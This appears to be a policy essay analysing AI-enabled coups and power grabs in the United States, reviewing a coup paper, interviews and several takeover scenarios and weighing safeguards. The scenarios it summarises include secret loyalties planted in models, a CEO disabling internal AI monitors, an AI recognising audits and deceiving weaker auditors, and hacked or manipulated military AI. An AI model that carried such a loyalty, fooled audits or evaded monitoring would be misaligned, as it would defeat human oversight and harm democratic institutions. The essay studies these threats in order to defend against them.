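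The risk factors can also reinforce one another. A president with exclusive access to an advanced AI could ask it how to get systems loyal to him adopted across the government, and a lab leader with such access could use it to hide a system's secret loyalty from auditors.

### Two families of routes to power

Some of the routes to a takeover that Davidson and colleagues describe depend on military AI. A plotter might exploit a chain of command that puts too many military machines under one person, use hidden loyalties built into the machines, hack them, or secretly build a new force. Leaders of AI labs need these routes most, because they can't claim any right to govern.

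AI could also make conventional coups and backsliding easier. Davidson and his co-authors report that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Few were in mature democracies. Davidson told AXRP that such democracies have been fairly robust against military coups but have looked much less so against executive coups, by which he means executive aggrandizement carried to completion. His main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

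AI could help such a leader even if the army never bought robots. Governments make little use of many of their legal powers because investigations take staff. Suppose an agency has enough investigators to examine 1 in 100 nonprofits each year. If AI examined all of them, it would probably find violations at many, and the leader could decide which ones to prosecute. Each case might be legally sound, so the abuse would show only in the pattern of who was prosecuted.

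A leader could also replace officials whose job is to stand up to him. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about electoral commissions. An American president would find it harder than most leaders to replace election officials, since the states run elections, but much of the federal government works directly under the president.

Governments that rely on oil revenue often become less accountable to their citizens because they don't need to tax them, and the same might happen to a government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies. Job losses and international tension caused by AI could add to the risk, since both coups and backsliding are more likely in times of upheaval.

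These conventional routes matter most for an elected president, because he already holds the powers that AI would strengthen. As Davidson told AXRP, a president does everything "in plain sight" and claims a legitimate reason for each step, so he doesn't risk exposure. He can also stop halfway and keep what he has gained, whereas a general who abandons a coup will probably go to prison. The AI doesn't have to be superhuman to sort through records or draft legal papers. The president could keep holding elections that the opposition had less and less chance of winning, which would be competitive authoritarianism rather than a coup.

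Davidson and his co-authors spend about seven pages on military AI and only about two on conventional coups and backsliding. They also don't define when backsliding becomes a coup, which a scenario writer would need to know.

### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want labs to put rules against helping with coups in their contracts with governments and in their model specifications, the real counterparts of AI 2027's Spec. Models would follow the law and refuse to help anyone give other models secret loyalties. Independent auditors would check the models, their training data and the code for such loyalties. The labs' security would have to work even against their own chief executives.

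Davidson and his co-authors propose that several labs supply the AI for military systems, so that a hidden loyalty in one lab's models couldn't compromise the whole force. They also propose that no single person command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. More tentatively, they suggest that such weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

The labs would also share their best systems with outsiders, including auditors and legislators from all the major parties. Much of this AI could be open to the public, but weapons design would stay restricted and several parts of government would supervise it. Davidson and his co-authors advise against merging the labs into one project unless other dangers make it necessary. AI 2027's slowdown ending depends on such a merger. Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed central project could be safer than the situation in 2025, when few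 rules constrained the labs or the president. He said he would still prefer several regulated projects.

Law-following AI is perhaps the most ambitious of these ideas. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson describes AIs that follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, instead of simply obeying a CEO or a president. If such AIs were in place early enough, they could keep power balanced even once events moved too fast for humans to follow.

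Someone still has to decide what the law means in a crisis. If AIs follow the intentions of the people who wrote their rules, those people gain enormous power. If AIs defer completely to a court, the court could stage a coup itself. An AI that relies on its own reading of the text might act on a loophole nobody had noticed. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that AIs could predict what Supreme Court justices acting in good faith would decide. That would help against a corrupt court, but the AI would still have to judge what good faith requires.

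An army that always obeyed the law could also be too obedient. Filan pointed out that American independence was illegal, and Davidson conceded that even a careful version of law-following AI might lock in too much. He added that a country that automates its army must decide in advance what the army would do if, say, California tried to secede.

### Which safeguards survive a backsliding government?

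Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. But they argue that a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own, that safeguards which cost little are harder to attack as wasteful, and that many would-be plotters are opportunists who would never try without an easy chance. They also say that even powerful people should want strong protections, because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power.

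That last reply is much less convincing for a sitting president who expects his own side to stay in charge. The table below shows what might happen to each safeguard under such a president. Its judgments are inferences from the argument, not findings by Davidson and his co-authors.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Under a president who is removing checks |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms that forbid abuse | A lab that notices a breach and can afford to object | Works only if courts protect the lab from punishment |
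| Audits for secret loyalty | Independent auditors with access to training data | Still useful against a lab leader, but little help against an AI that openly obeys the president |
| Several suppliers | A defense department that wants them | Protects the president from the labs more than it protects the country from the president |
| Shared access | Labs and officials willing to share | The White House can cite secrecy to exclude Congress, the states and the opposition |
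| Limits on how much force one person commands | A statute, or a directive from the department | The administration can withdraw a directive, while a statute needs courts and officials who will enforce it |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Whoever trains it and whoever interprets the law | Blocks plainly illegal orders, but not powers that a deferential Congress or court has granted |
| Whistleblowing | Human staff and a free press | Weakens as AI replaces the staff |

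Most safeguards against a lab leader need a lawful government to impose them, and most safeguards against a president need independent labs, courts or legislators. A president who controlled both the government and the labs would therefore defeat nearly all of them. If developers had already trained AI systems to refuse to help with a takeover, that safeguard might last a little longer, because someone would first have to retrain or replace the systems. The delay could give a court or a newspaper time to act, if it was still willing.

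In 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered contracts between companies and governments a particularly promising safeguard. Forethought's 2026 follow-up argues instead that companies are badly placed to police what governments do with their models, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep any record of how the models are used. It adds that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has at least made Congress pay attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance.

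It therefore turns to Congress, which has to pass defense and intelligence bills every year and could use them to set rules for government AI. The proposals include keeping logs of AI use as federal records, sending automatic alerts about suspicious behavior to congressional committees or special courts, and letting whistleblowers in secret programs talk to Congress. A hostile agency head would find these measures harder to undo than an internal directive. They would still depend on a Congress willing to investigate, and the author hopes that the party opposed to the president may soon control it. The author also accepts that some rules could slow the government's use of AI, which would be a real disadvantage if less democratic countries were moving faster.

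### Would armies and rival labs get in the way?

Armed forces often adopt new technology slowly, and they have good reason to be careful with autonomous weapons. Davidson and colleagues accept this but expect competition between countries to push armed forces to rush. Militaries already use general-purpose AI. According to Forethought, Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly involved in the American raid on Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting in the fighting with Iran. But these uses are far from replacing soldiers, which the most dramatic routes to power require.

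Davidson himself raised a further difficulty on the podcast AXRP. A real automated force would contain hundreds of different systems, contractors would review the designs, and the military already worries about Chinese infiltration. A lab leader would have to keep a hidden loyalty from being discovered under these conditions, and a better test invented five years later might still expose him. These obstacles mostly apply to a company, and would do much less to stop a commander in chief who openly demanded obedience. They would do nothing to stop a president who used AI only in civilian agencies.

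Filan also asked why other people wouldn't use their own powerful AI to stop a plotter. A plotter with exclusive access would have better AI than they do. In the case of singular loyalty, the government decides what software runs on its machines, and nobody else can legally install their own. Davidson thinks two independent labs would provide much of the protection against a corporate coup, because each could audit the other's models, and one lab's AI could control a robot while the other's had the power to shut it down. Having two labs would provide little protection against the White House if both obeyed it.

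The plotter's caution might also be an obstacle. Filan suggested that a CEO who hid a loyalty inside an AI should fear that the AI was also hiding goals of its own. Davidson answered that the company might have good evidence that it wasn't, and that many companies would probably deploy their models widely despite some risk. But he conceded that a lab seriously worried about losing control would hesitate to push its AI into the military quickly, which a corporate coup would probably require. This is a reasonable source of hope, but only if someone reckless enough to attempt a coup would still be careful about AI safety.

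### Could the plotters keep power?

Seizing a government is often easier than running one. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson described a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment, so anyone writing such a scenario must also explain why the available means of correction fail.

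Davidson and his co-authors offer automation as the explanation. If a new ruler could replace strikers, protesting officials and eventually his own allies with AI, he wouldn't need their cooperation. But replacing them completely would require AI and robots to run hospitals, farms and power stations, which is much more than a plotter needs to win a standoff in the capital. Until then, the ruler would still need many of the people he had just overthrown, and they could make the country very hard to govern.

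Backsliding leaves more room for correction. Davidson used Hungary as his best recent example of a democracy losing its checks, and Orbán lost an election there eight months after the interview. An AI-assisted leader might avoid such a defeat by steering public opinion or prosecuting the opposition more thoroughly. But that depends on how much stronger AI would make him, and Hungary's voters overcame considerable state pressure without any AI advantage of their own.

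### Can fear of a coup justify one?

Warnings about coups can also give people an excuse to seize control first. The President and the company insider reason this way in AI 2027, and Davidson and colleagues list fear of a worse outcome among the possible motives for seizing power. A president who took over a lab and installed his allies, or a lab leader who kept the best models to himself, would gain the exclusive access that makes another kind of coup easier.

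Their main answer is to spread control among people who don't trust one another. A measure that gives the opposition, the courts and independent auditors access to a lab is much harder to abuse than one that replaces its board with the president's friends. Davidson applied the same principle when Filan asked whether employees should secretly alter a model to stop it helping with coups. The idea made him nervous because it closely resembles planting a secret loyalty, and he thought all such tampering should be taboo. In many settings, he also prefers to talk about "system integrity" and the rule of law, because "coup" sounds like an accusation.

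This answer is reasonable, but it assumes people can still agree on which institutions are neutral. In a polarized country, the president's supporters may see an independent auditor as another opponent, and his opponents may see every new appointee as part of a takeover. Each side can then weaken the checks while claiming to defend them.

### How likely is it?

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10 percent, but called the number "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will develop superintelligence and that their leaders will want somewhat more power. He is less sure that anybody would do something as outrageous as planting a secret loyalty in an AI system, or that the plan would work. He very roughly gave two uncertain steps a 40 percent chance each, which makes 16 percent for both. As he explained this, he began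 to wonder whether his estimate should be higher, since a coup could come from either a lab or the White House.

He gave about the same probability to a takeover by AI itself. He ranked AI-enabled coups just behind it in importance, but thought extra work on coups would do more good because so few people were working on them. Forethought's 2026 piece also treats the two dangers as similarly important.

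Davidson gave no end date for his 10 percent estimate and didn't say what he assumed about Congress, the courts or the next election. He did mention that many commentators believed serious backsliding was already under way in the United States. If he didn't factor that into his estimate, it may apply only to a country with stronger checks on power.

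## Which scenarios tell the story of a takeover in the United States?

At least eight published stories follow a seizure of power to its end, and there are probably more. Four of the eight clearly take place in the United States. Each of these gives power to someone different: the head of a government AI project, a company CEO, a group of company executives or a president. The remaining four are each a paragraph long and don't name the country. A story has to be more specific than an estimate like Davidson's, because its author must decide whether Congress objects and whether the soldiers obey.

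### Five short takeovers

Davidson and colleagues include five of the eight scenarios in their coup paper. The one set in the United States begins in 2030, when the government merges frontier AI development into Project Prometheus and gives Dr. Nathan Reeves very broad authority over it. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. As superintelligence approaches, he worries that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making every later system secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect this loyalty because no other organization has AI as good as his. The military then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that all serve Reeves. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.

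Reeves doesn't start out wanting to rule, which fits the paper's view that the most likely plotters want much less at first. But nobody in Congress seems to ask how many people still work on the country's most important government project. A committee that asked could have raised the alarm years before the robots moved. The vignette doesn't explain whether secrecy, deference or neglect kept Congress from asking.

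In another vignette, a few senior officials, including the President, have sole access to the best hacking tools, and robots are replacing the country's soldiers. When the legislature opposes his plans, the President hacks the robots, disables some of them and uses the rest to impose martial law. He then disbands the legislature. Presumably he has to hack the robots because they would refuse an unlawful order, which means this check works until he breaks it. The legislature is also still independent enough to oppose him.

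In a scenario by Davidson and colleagues, a company CEO takes power after his AI has replaced all his employees and invented years' worth of technology in months. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the robots make an army of tiny drones to neutralize key officials. Davidson and colleagues explain in a footnote that antitrust law might come too late because complex cases often take years and American law allows a monopoly that hasn't behaved anticompetitively. They think a CEO is more likely to build up industry and convert it to military use when challenged than to build a secret army from the start.

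Two of the takeovers need no robot soldiers. In one, officers with clearance for the strongest cyber tools hack the AI adviser that most military personnel use, so that it tells them all at once that the coup already has broad support. Since soldiers try to end up on the winning side, few resist. In the other, an elected head of state puts all frontier AI under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. He wins landslides with targeted messages, prosecutes opponents selectively, and stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power to justify emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can meaningfully oppose him. This second vignette describes executive aggrandizement throughout, but it is too short to show which vote or court case he might have lost.

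Davidson and his co-authors also sketch only the beginning of a takeover. A popular president announces that AI will run much of the executive branch, put his directives first and check only minimally whether they are legal. The press protests and officials resign, but the courts, under pressure from the president, let him go ahead. No other vignette in the paper includes a court ruling.

### A CEO behind the president

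Alex Kastner wrote *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* for the AI Futures Project in October 2025. The story borrows the company, models and dates of AI 2027. In July 2027, OpenBrain's CEO expects the government to realize how powerful AI has become and then nationalize his company, regulate it out of existence or misuse its AI. He wants a good future for humanity, and he also likes being in control.

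OpenBrain's CEO lacks the skill to plant a secret loyalty in the company's AIs himself and doesn't dare ask his engineers, so he uses a version of the company's model that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. The main obstacle is the AI systems that monitor the company for suspicious activity and alert human staff. In August the CEO claims to be investigating Chinese spies and persuades a few submissive employees to give him the access he still lacks. With the monitors off, copies of the model retrain OpenBrain's AIs on corrupted data. The next model, Agent-4, appears to follow the company's Spec but serves the CEO.

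In this version, the President creates the Oversight Committee by executive order soon afterwards, and it reports to him. The CEO loses his special access, which no longer matters. When other members think about taking more power for themselves, Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks.

In early 2028 the President uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain the rival projects' computing power. The rival CEOs suspect that OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-5, has a hidden loyalty, and they demand that their own AIs audit it. The government agrees, but Agent-5 recognizes the tests and deceives the weaker auditors, and the clean results make the rivals look merely envious.

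By late 2028, Agent-5 advises nearly every ambitious person, but it gives the CEO and his allies better advice and occasionally sabotages his opponents. It also makes social media slightly more favorable to him. A politician close to the CEO wins the presidential election and appoints him as an adviser, and the CEO gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him. Congress and the President keep their titles, but foreign diplomats negotiate with the CEO first.

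An earlier draft ended in a military coup. Kastner dropped that ending because an AI capable of overpowering the army could probably take power by less heavy-handed means. A footnote describes how the CEO could become president between elections, much as Gerald Ford did in 1974. The vice president resigns over a scandal, the president nominates the CEO as the replacement, and then the president leaves office too. The footnote doesn't mention that both houses of Congress would have to confirm the nominee.

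In the forum discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, readers debated whether such gentle manipulation would be enough. One critic doubted that it could multiply a CEO's odds of success by more than about ten, which would raise a 1 percent chance to about 9 percent. The critic didn't think TikTok could ever have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power, and expected the losers to notice if anyone tried something similar.

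Another reader pointed out that AI 2027 rates Agent-5 as wildly superhuman at politics. The critic then accepted that an AI with such skills would succeed more often than not, but was still unsure how much Agent-5 could do. Kastner thought that even an AI no better than the best human politicians would have a good chance if it knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence on them all. Nobody has evidence from a system like that, so this crucial step in the story is based mostly on intuition.

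### What the 2 to 20 percent refers to

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* gives the AI Futures Project team's guesses at the chance that a CEO uses AI to become dictator, if AI itself doesn't take over. They range from 2 to 20 percent. The sentence before these estimates mentions a dictator of the world, so the team probably means more than control of the United States, though the wording is ambiguous.

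The team's figure assumes no AI takeover, so the overall probability of a CEO dictatorship is lower. If a reader gives AI takeover a 40 percent chance, for example, the overall probability is 0.6 times the team's figure, or between 1.2 and 12 percent. The team's figure has no end date and excludes presidents and generals, and the team says it would be larger if it included a group seizing power together. Davidson's rough 10 percent is for an AI-enabled coup in the United States by anyone, so the two estimates can't confirm or contradict each other.

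Kastner calls his plot one of a few stories that seem about equally likely to him. It assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want but nobody else can check what those goals are. Kastner admits that these assumptions are in tension. A CEO who can't inspect his AI's goals can't be sure that it serves him, and from the outside his victory would look the same as one in which the AI was using him and would later turn on him.

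### Executives who never have to seize anything

Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the coup paper, describes a slower takeover in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research, and its competitors, some of them Chinese, do the same within months. The US government responds with Project Fortress, which puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and lab executives. Apex gets only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

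By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The President proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory if he blocks it, and the proposal fails. Voters who ask their personal AI advisers about the merger hear that it serves the national interest, usually from a model that Apex or Paradox made. By 2035 the two companies' executives could openly take over the council, but they don't need to, because their systems draft most proposals and evaluate the alternatives.

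The President seems to have the legal power to fight the merger, but he loses because Apex controls all his sources of advice. A few independent economists with good AI of their own might have changed the outcome, so this takeover looks easier to prevent than the robot coups, at least until the early 2030s. No judge or member of Congress appears in the story, although a merger this large would normally interest both.

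Hadshar described a more political version in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi. Qureshi doubted that Americans would give up political rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar agreed that they would probably keep the vote. In her scenario, small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from the big technology companies, so every candidate approves of those companies. Most people have no job and vote for whoever offers the best state benefits. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

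This differs from competitive authoritarianism because votes could be counted honestly and either party could win without changing who makes the important decisions. The usual warning signs of backsliding, such as jailed opponents or altered election rules, might never appear.

### A president who starts with the labs

The longest of these stories about a president is "The Prompt of Power", a chapter by the programmer Jordan Fisher (2025) in *Liberty by Design*. It follows events from inside an AI lab a few years from now. Fisher calls the ruler only "a single executive", but this person is almost certainly the president, since they control the FBI, the CIA and the Justice Department.

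The lab's AI is improving itself so fast that a researcher could take ideas worth a fortune to a competitor. The lab therefore isolates its researchers from one another, so few of them know what the AI is doing. Then a general complains to the president that the military's AI keeps refusing orders it considers unethical. The president raises this with the labs, and the general threatens to hang the lab's leaders for treason if a refusal ever gets a soldier killed. The government contract is the lab's largest source of income. A handful of people remove the AI's ethical limits without anyone else noticing.

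The government runs this AI in its own data centers, where the lab can't see what it does. At first it makes public services excellent and cuts their cost, and even the opposition has little to complain about. Midterm elections take place, but Congress can't keep up with a superintelligent executive branch. The automated agencies then manufacture scandals about the lab leaders, present the labs as a danger and take control of them and their data centers. Cures for cancer and heart disease arrive, and eggs become nearly free. Meanwhile, the government purges dissenters and the opposition and strips the courts of most of their power, and parts of the population start to disappear.

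Fisher covers the courts' loss of power in a single sentence. He doesn't say whether judges ruled against the government and were ignored, or whether Congress cut their jurisdiction. He is much more precise about the lab, where one angry meeting and an important customer are enough to bring about the decisive surrender.

### The eight takeovers side by side

The last column of the table and most of the column on the first check to fail are inferences from each plot, since the scenarios seldom state these points.

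| Story | Who seizes power | American or national institutions at the start | First check to fail | Is the law broken openly? | Last good chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reeves, in Davidson and colleagues | Head of a government AI project | Apparently normal | Researchers who could object | Only at the end | Before AI replaces the researchers |
| Hacked robots, in Davidson and colleagues | President | A legislature that resists him | Soldiers who could refuse | Yes | Before robots replace enough soldiers |
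| Drone army, in Davidson and colleagues | Company CEO | A government willing to break up a monopoly | Employees who could object | Yes | Before the company has its own robot factories |
| Landslides, in Davidson and colleagues | Head of state | Competitive elections | Rivals' access to equally good AI | Only at the end | Before the new agency controls all frontier AI |
| False advice, in Davidson and colleagues | Military officers | A civilian government in charge | Reliable information within the army | Yes | Before most of the army relies on one AI adviser |
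| *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* | Company CEO | Working, but slow to understand AI | The company's internal monitoring | No | August 2027, before the secret retraining |
| *Extreme power concentration*, in 80,000 Hours | Executives of two companies | Apparently normal | Independent advice to the council | No | The proposed merger in 2032 |
| "The Prompt of Power", in Fisher | President | Intact, but few people willing to object | Lab researchers who could blow the whistle | Secretly at first, then without resistance | The general's demand, or perhaps the midterms |

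In most of the stories, the first check to fail is inside a company, an army or a government project, and Congress or the courts matter only later. Once AI has replaced the people who might reveal the plot, outsiders have little reason to investigate, so the chance to stop it usually passes before the public knows about it.

Kastner is the most optimistic about using that chance. He thinks a government that took the danger seriously could stop company insiders from planting loyalties in AI systems, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing bad goals of its own. The government would need early transparency about what labs are doing and monitoring that even a CEO couldn't switch off.

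Fisher proposes giving Congress AI as strong as the president's, full access to the records of the executive branch's AI, and the power to quickly suspend payments for its computing. He warns that even a month's delay could allow the equivalent of years of damage. These measures would let Congress counter a plot as fast as it unfolded, provided that its majority wanted to.

### Are the usurpers usually company leaders?

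Of the eight stories, three end with company leaders in power, three with a president or head of state, one with an appointed official and one with a group of officers. That is too few to establish a general pattern, but the level of detail is uneven. Kastner's story describes a CEO's plot with dates and footnotes on alternative methods, while two of the three stories about heads of state are a paragraph each and set in an unnamed country. Of the four stories set in the United States, only Fisher's has the president as the usurper.

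Kastner chose a CEO because he thinks the people who run AI companies are in a good position to take over if the future depends on AI. He adds that people in the industry have long had this fear. Emails that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman show that OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", meaning one based on human-level AI. In one of them, Ilya Sutskever named Demis, presumably Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as a possible dictator. Kastner also says that a head of state could do the same, and a reader on the AI Futures Project blog asked for a version with the president.

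Davidson and colleagues name project leaders, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. Fisher worries about whoever holds office for two reasons. First, the executive branch already has far more staff than Congress, so it gains the most when AI multiplies the work staff can do. Second, AI could strengthen the motive to seize power. Rich people in a free country currently live better than most dictators, who rule over poverty and fear assassination. But if machines did all the work, a dictator could own the whole economy and be richer than anyone in a free society.

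The argument about staff is convincing and applies as soon as AI can do office work. The argument about wealth applies only in a fully automated economy, which would probably arrive well after the events in his story. A president who acted earlier would still depend on millions of workers and would need another motive, such as fear of prosecution or of the other party.

A CEO may also make a better villain for a story, though none of these authors says so. He commits his crime in secret on a particular day, which is easier to plot than a president's gradual erosion of democracy. A writer who makes the president the villain also risks seeming to accuse the one in office. Kastner adds a disclaimer that any resemblance to real people is coincidental, and a story about a president would need it even more.

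Who seizes power in a scenario affects which remedies look sensible. A reader who knew only Kastner's story would probably want the White House involved in the labs as early as possible, while one who knew only Fisher's would want to keep it out. Hadshar told Qureshi that audits for secret loyalty could help prevent a company coup but also weaken companies as a check on the government. An audit might, for example, expose a hidden way for a well-meaning lab to switch off its AI if a president misused it. Officials could also abuse government oversight of labs.

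### Do the institutions break, or were they already broken?

Most of these stories begin with working institutions, which are then defeated by deception, speed or force. Kastner lists his assumptions: developers can control AI's goals, nobody can verify those goals, one company leads, and its CEO is hungry for power. His plot also relies on a functioning constitution, which he doesn't list. The government imposes oversight, allows the rivals' audit and holds the 2028 election on time. In the terms used for AI 2027, the functioning constitution is an unstated default.

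Fisher's story comes closest to opening with democracy already weakened. Congress, the courts and elections all exist at the start, but the mood has changed. Nobody asks a question when the lab announces its new government policy, and those who know about the AI no longer have the energy to object. Fisher doesn't say what caused this. The unfinished vignette about the popular president may also begin with weakened courts, since they respond to his pressure, but it could instead describe the moment when they first give in. None of the stories opens with a president who already ignores court orders or a Congress that does whatever he wants.

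These plots would change if they started under different political conditions. The president who hacks his own robots would have no reason to do so if the legislature already obeyed him. He could get his program passed, and perhaps have the robots' rules rewritten by statute, without imposing martial law, which the world would notice. In Fisher's story, if the lab had been willing to sue and a court willing to protect it, the general's threat might have ended in a hearing, with the AI's ethical limits still in place.

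It is hard to predict whether weak checks on the president would help or hurt Kastner's CEO. They would make it easier for the president to hand him the rival labs' computing power, which the CEO needs. But a president free of those checks might have taken over OpenBrain in 2026, before the CEO had an AI that could plant a secret loyalty to him. Kastner mentions that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him. If the president removed the CEO that early, the threat would come from the president instead.

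## Do other AI scenarios assume that the American constitution holds?

Most other AI scenarios assume that the American constitution holds. The most detailed, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), also assumes that American leaders will make unusually good decisions. Also called Plan A, it describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. It comes from the team behind *AI 2027*, but it is "a recommendation, not a prediction". The main exception is an essay by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, who lists the slide of democracies into authoritarianism among the ways the arrival of advanced AI could go badly.

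### What Plan A asks of American politics

In Plan A, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but an American president concludes that neither the US nor China will slow down alone and proposes that they regulate AI jointly. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A but isn't a listed co-author, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, track down about 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect. AI then improves only up to a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use huge numbers of these AIs to work out how to make smarter AI safe.

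The scenario's two candidates in the 2028 election "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail", according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the announcement. In 2029 the winner could choose any of five strategies: make a deal with China, sabotage Chinese projects, use the American lead to work on safety, race ahead, or shut AI development down. None of these branches is about whether the vote was fair or the loser accepted it.

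A president who chose the deal would have to force AI companies to publish how they train their models. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by an employee of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes this as "strong-arming the world's most powerful companies" into giving up very valuable secrets. Its author expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors. The companies would also have grounds to sue, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, and the government must pay for property it takes.

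Congress would also have to act. In the scenario, it passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. Later, as AI takes over most office work, every American receives a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033. For about 340 million people, that comes to $8.5 trillion a year, more than the federal government spent in 2025. Alexander argues that explosive growth makes this easy to afford. But only Congress can authorize the spending, so it would have to create the largest program in American history within about four years of the deal.

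The dividend also creates a new way to abuse power. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have paid work, and most of the rest presumably depend on the dividend. A president who could delay payments to people under investigation, or to everyone in a state that opposes the administration, would have far more leverage over ordinary voters than presidents have now.

The deal has to last from about 2029 to 2040. In that time Americans elect a president in 2032 and 2036, and a new House of Representatives five times. The president elected in 2028 has to leave office by January 2037 under the Twenty-Second Amendment, so at least one successor, quite possibly from the other party, must also keep the deal.

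Alexander thinks the biggest danger of moving too slowly is that the deal will break down. One of his precedents is the nuclear agreement with Iran, which "barely made it two years". President Obama made that agreement in 2015 without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. An American election contributed more to its end than any Iranian cheating did. Plan A includes extensive measures to detect hidden chips, but inspectors can't do much to stop a president from openly withdrawing.

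In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo now says the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This would make Congress more important at the start, because a domestic law can't be presented as diplomacy. Supporters are asking what such a law would contain, as in the LessWrong post *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*.

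### How the plan tries to spread power

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, does worry about American democracy. He tells Rodriguez that a president couldn't easily use nuclear weapons to become dictator, because they are of little use in domestic politics. Superintelligence would be extremely useful there, he says, and he sees "a very real chance that the US would no longer be a democracy". He gives this as a reason for Americans to want the deal.

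The plan would spread power. Labs would have to publish their research, including how they give models their values, but conversations with customers would stay private. Slower progress and open research would let more companies in more countries catch up with the leaders. Each country would regulate its own companies, so no global regulator could take control of them all. Voters, politicians and journalists would get trustworthy AI advisers, which Alexander hopes would revive a "usually sclerotic political system".

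These measures work well against a company leader who wants exclusive access or a secret loyalty. They would also give Congress and the opposition access to AI about as good as the president's. Like audits, they would do much less about singular loyalty, because a president can demand it openly.

Plan A also tries to make progress reversible. If the deal collapses, both countries lose the data centers they built under it. China might hold a kill switch for the new American ones, or each country might build its data centers where the other could destroy them without starting a war, with American ones in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. A president would therefore gain less by breaking the deal to race.

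This makes China one of the stronger checks on the American president. If a president seized the data centers to build superintelligence, China could destroy many of them. But China would have no such reason to act if he kept to the deal and used permitted AI to choose which opponents to prosecute.

Under the chip rules, chip factories and their customers would register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Some critics called the rules Orwellian. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replies that governments have long regulated foods such as eggs or milk in much the same way.

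He is right that this is ordinary regulation, but ordinary regulation was also enough for Orbán's government to pressure the owner of Origo. Under Plan A, every serious AI company would need a license for the data centers it depends on. The rules are fairly safe if a company can challenge a refusal in court and win, but much less safe otherwise.

### What if a president abuses the arrangement?

The clearest reply comes from a member of the Plan A team, in a LessWrong discussion of the critical review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* The team member accepts that the two governments could start with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, such as one that stops AI companies from promising to delete customers' data. But they ask whether this isn't "also an argument against the other plans on offer too", and whether the critic has a better way to stop governments from becoming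 authoritarian. Plan A at least spreads frontier AI among more companies and lets the public see more of what they do.

This is a reasonable answer to someone who prefers another plan, but the plans would leave an authoritarian president with different tools. A race could give him superintelligence within a few years, which is presumably the worst case. A long shutdown would give him a register of chips but no AI much better than today's. Plan A would give him the register, the licenses, a population that depends on federal payments and, by the mid-2030s, AI that can do nearly any official's job. Its safeguards might still outweigh these powers, but only a comparison of the plans under such a president can show whether they do.

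The plan's last safeguard comes around 2040. Once everyone is confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them control of what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", including the nuclear weapons, while people keep control of everyday policy. If someone attempts a coup and tries to launch the missiles, "an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and it says no".

This could stop a self-coup that relied on force, but executive aggrandizement mostly happens in the policy layer, where a leader can replace election officials or pack a court without needing the missiles. By the time of the handover, presidents have also had very capable AI for eleven years without such a guardian. And if each country gives the AIs its own values, as Alexander thinks likely, a country that had lost its democracy by 2039 might give them its ruler's values.

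AI Futures Project writes in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the scenario, that it only "briefly discussed" American governance, is especially uncertain about it and considers it further outside its expertise than other topics. It invites proposals for a regulator that industry can't capture and for broader government reforms, up to constitutional amendments. It expects tens of trillions of dollars of industry pressure against regulation and immense public pressure for it.

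### Would America ever do this?

Alexander himself raises the most obvious objection to Plan A, which is that its America "makes only good choices" and is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", under a hypothetical "wise statesman president". But the scenario requires other countries to behave believably, and the team spent much of its effort working out why China would agree.

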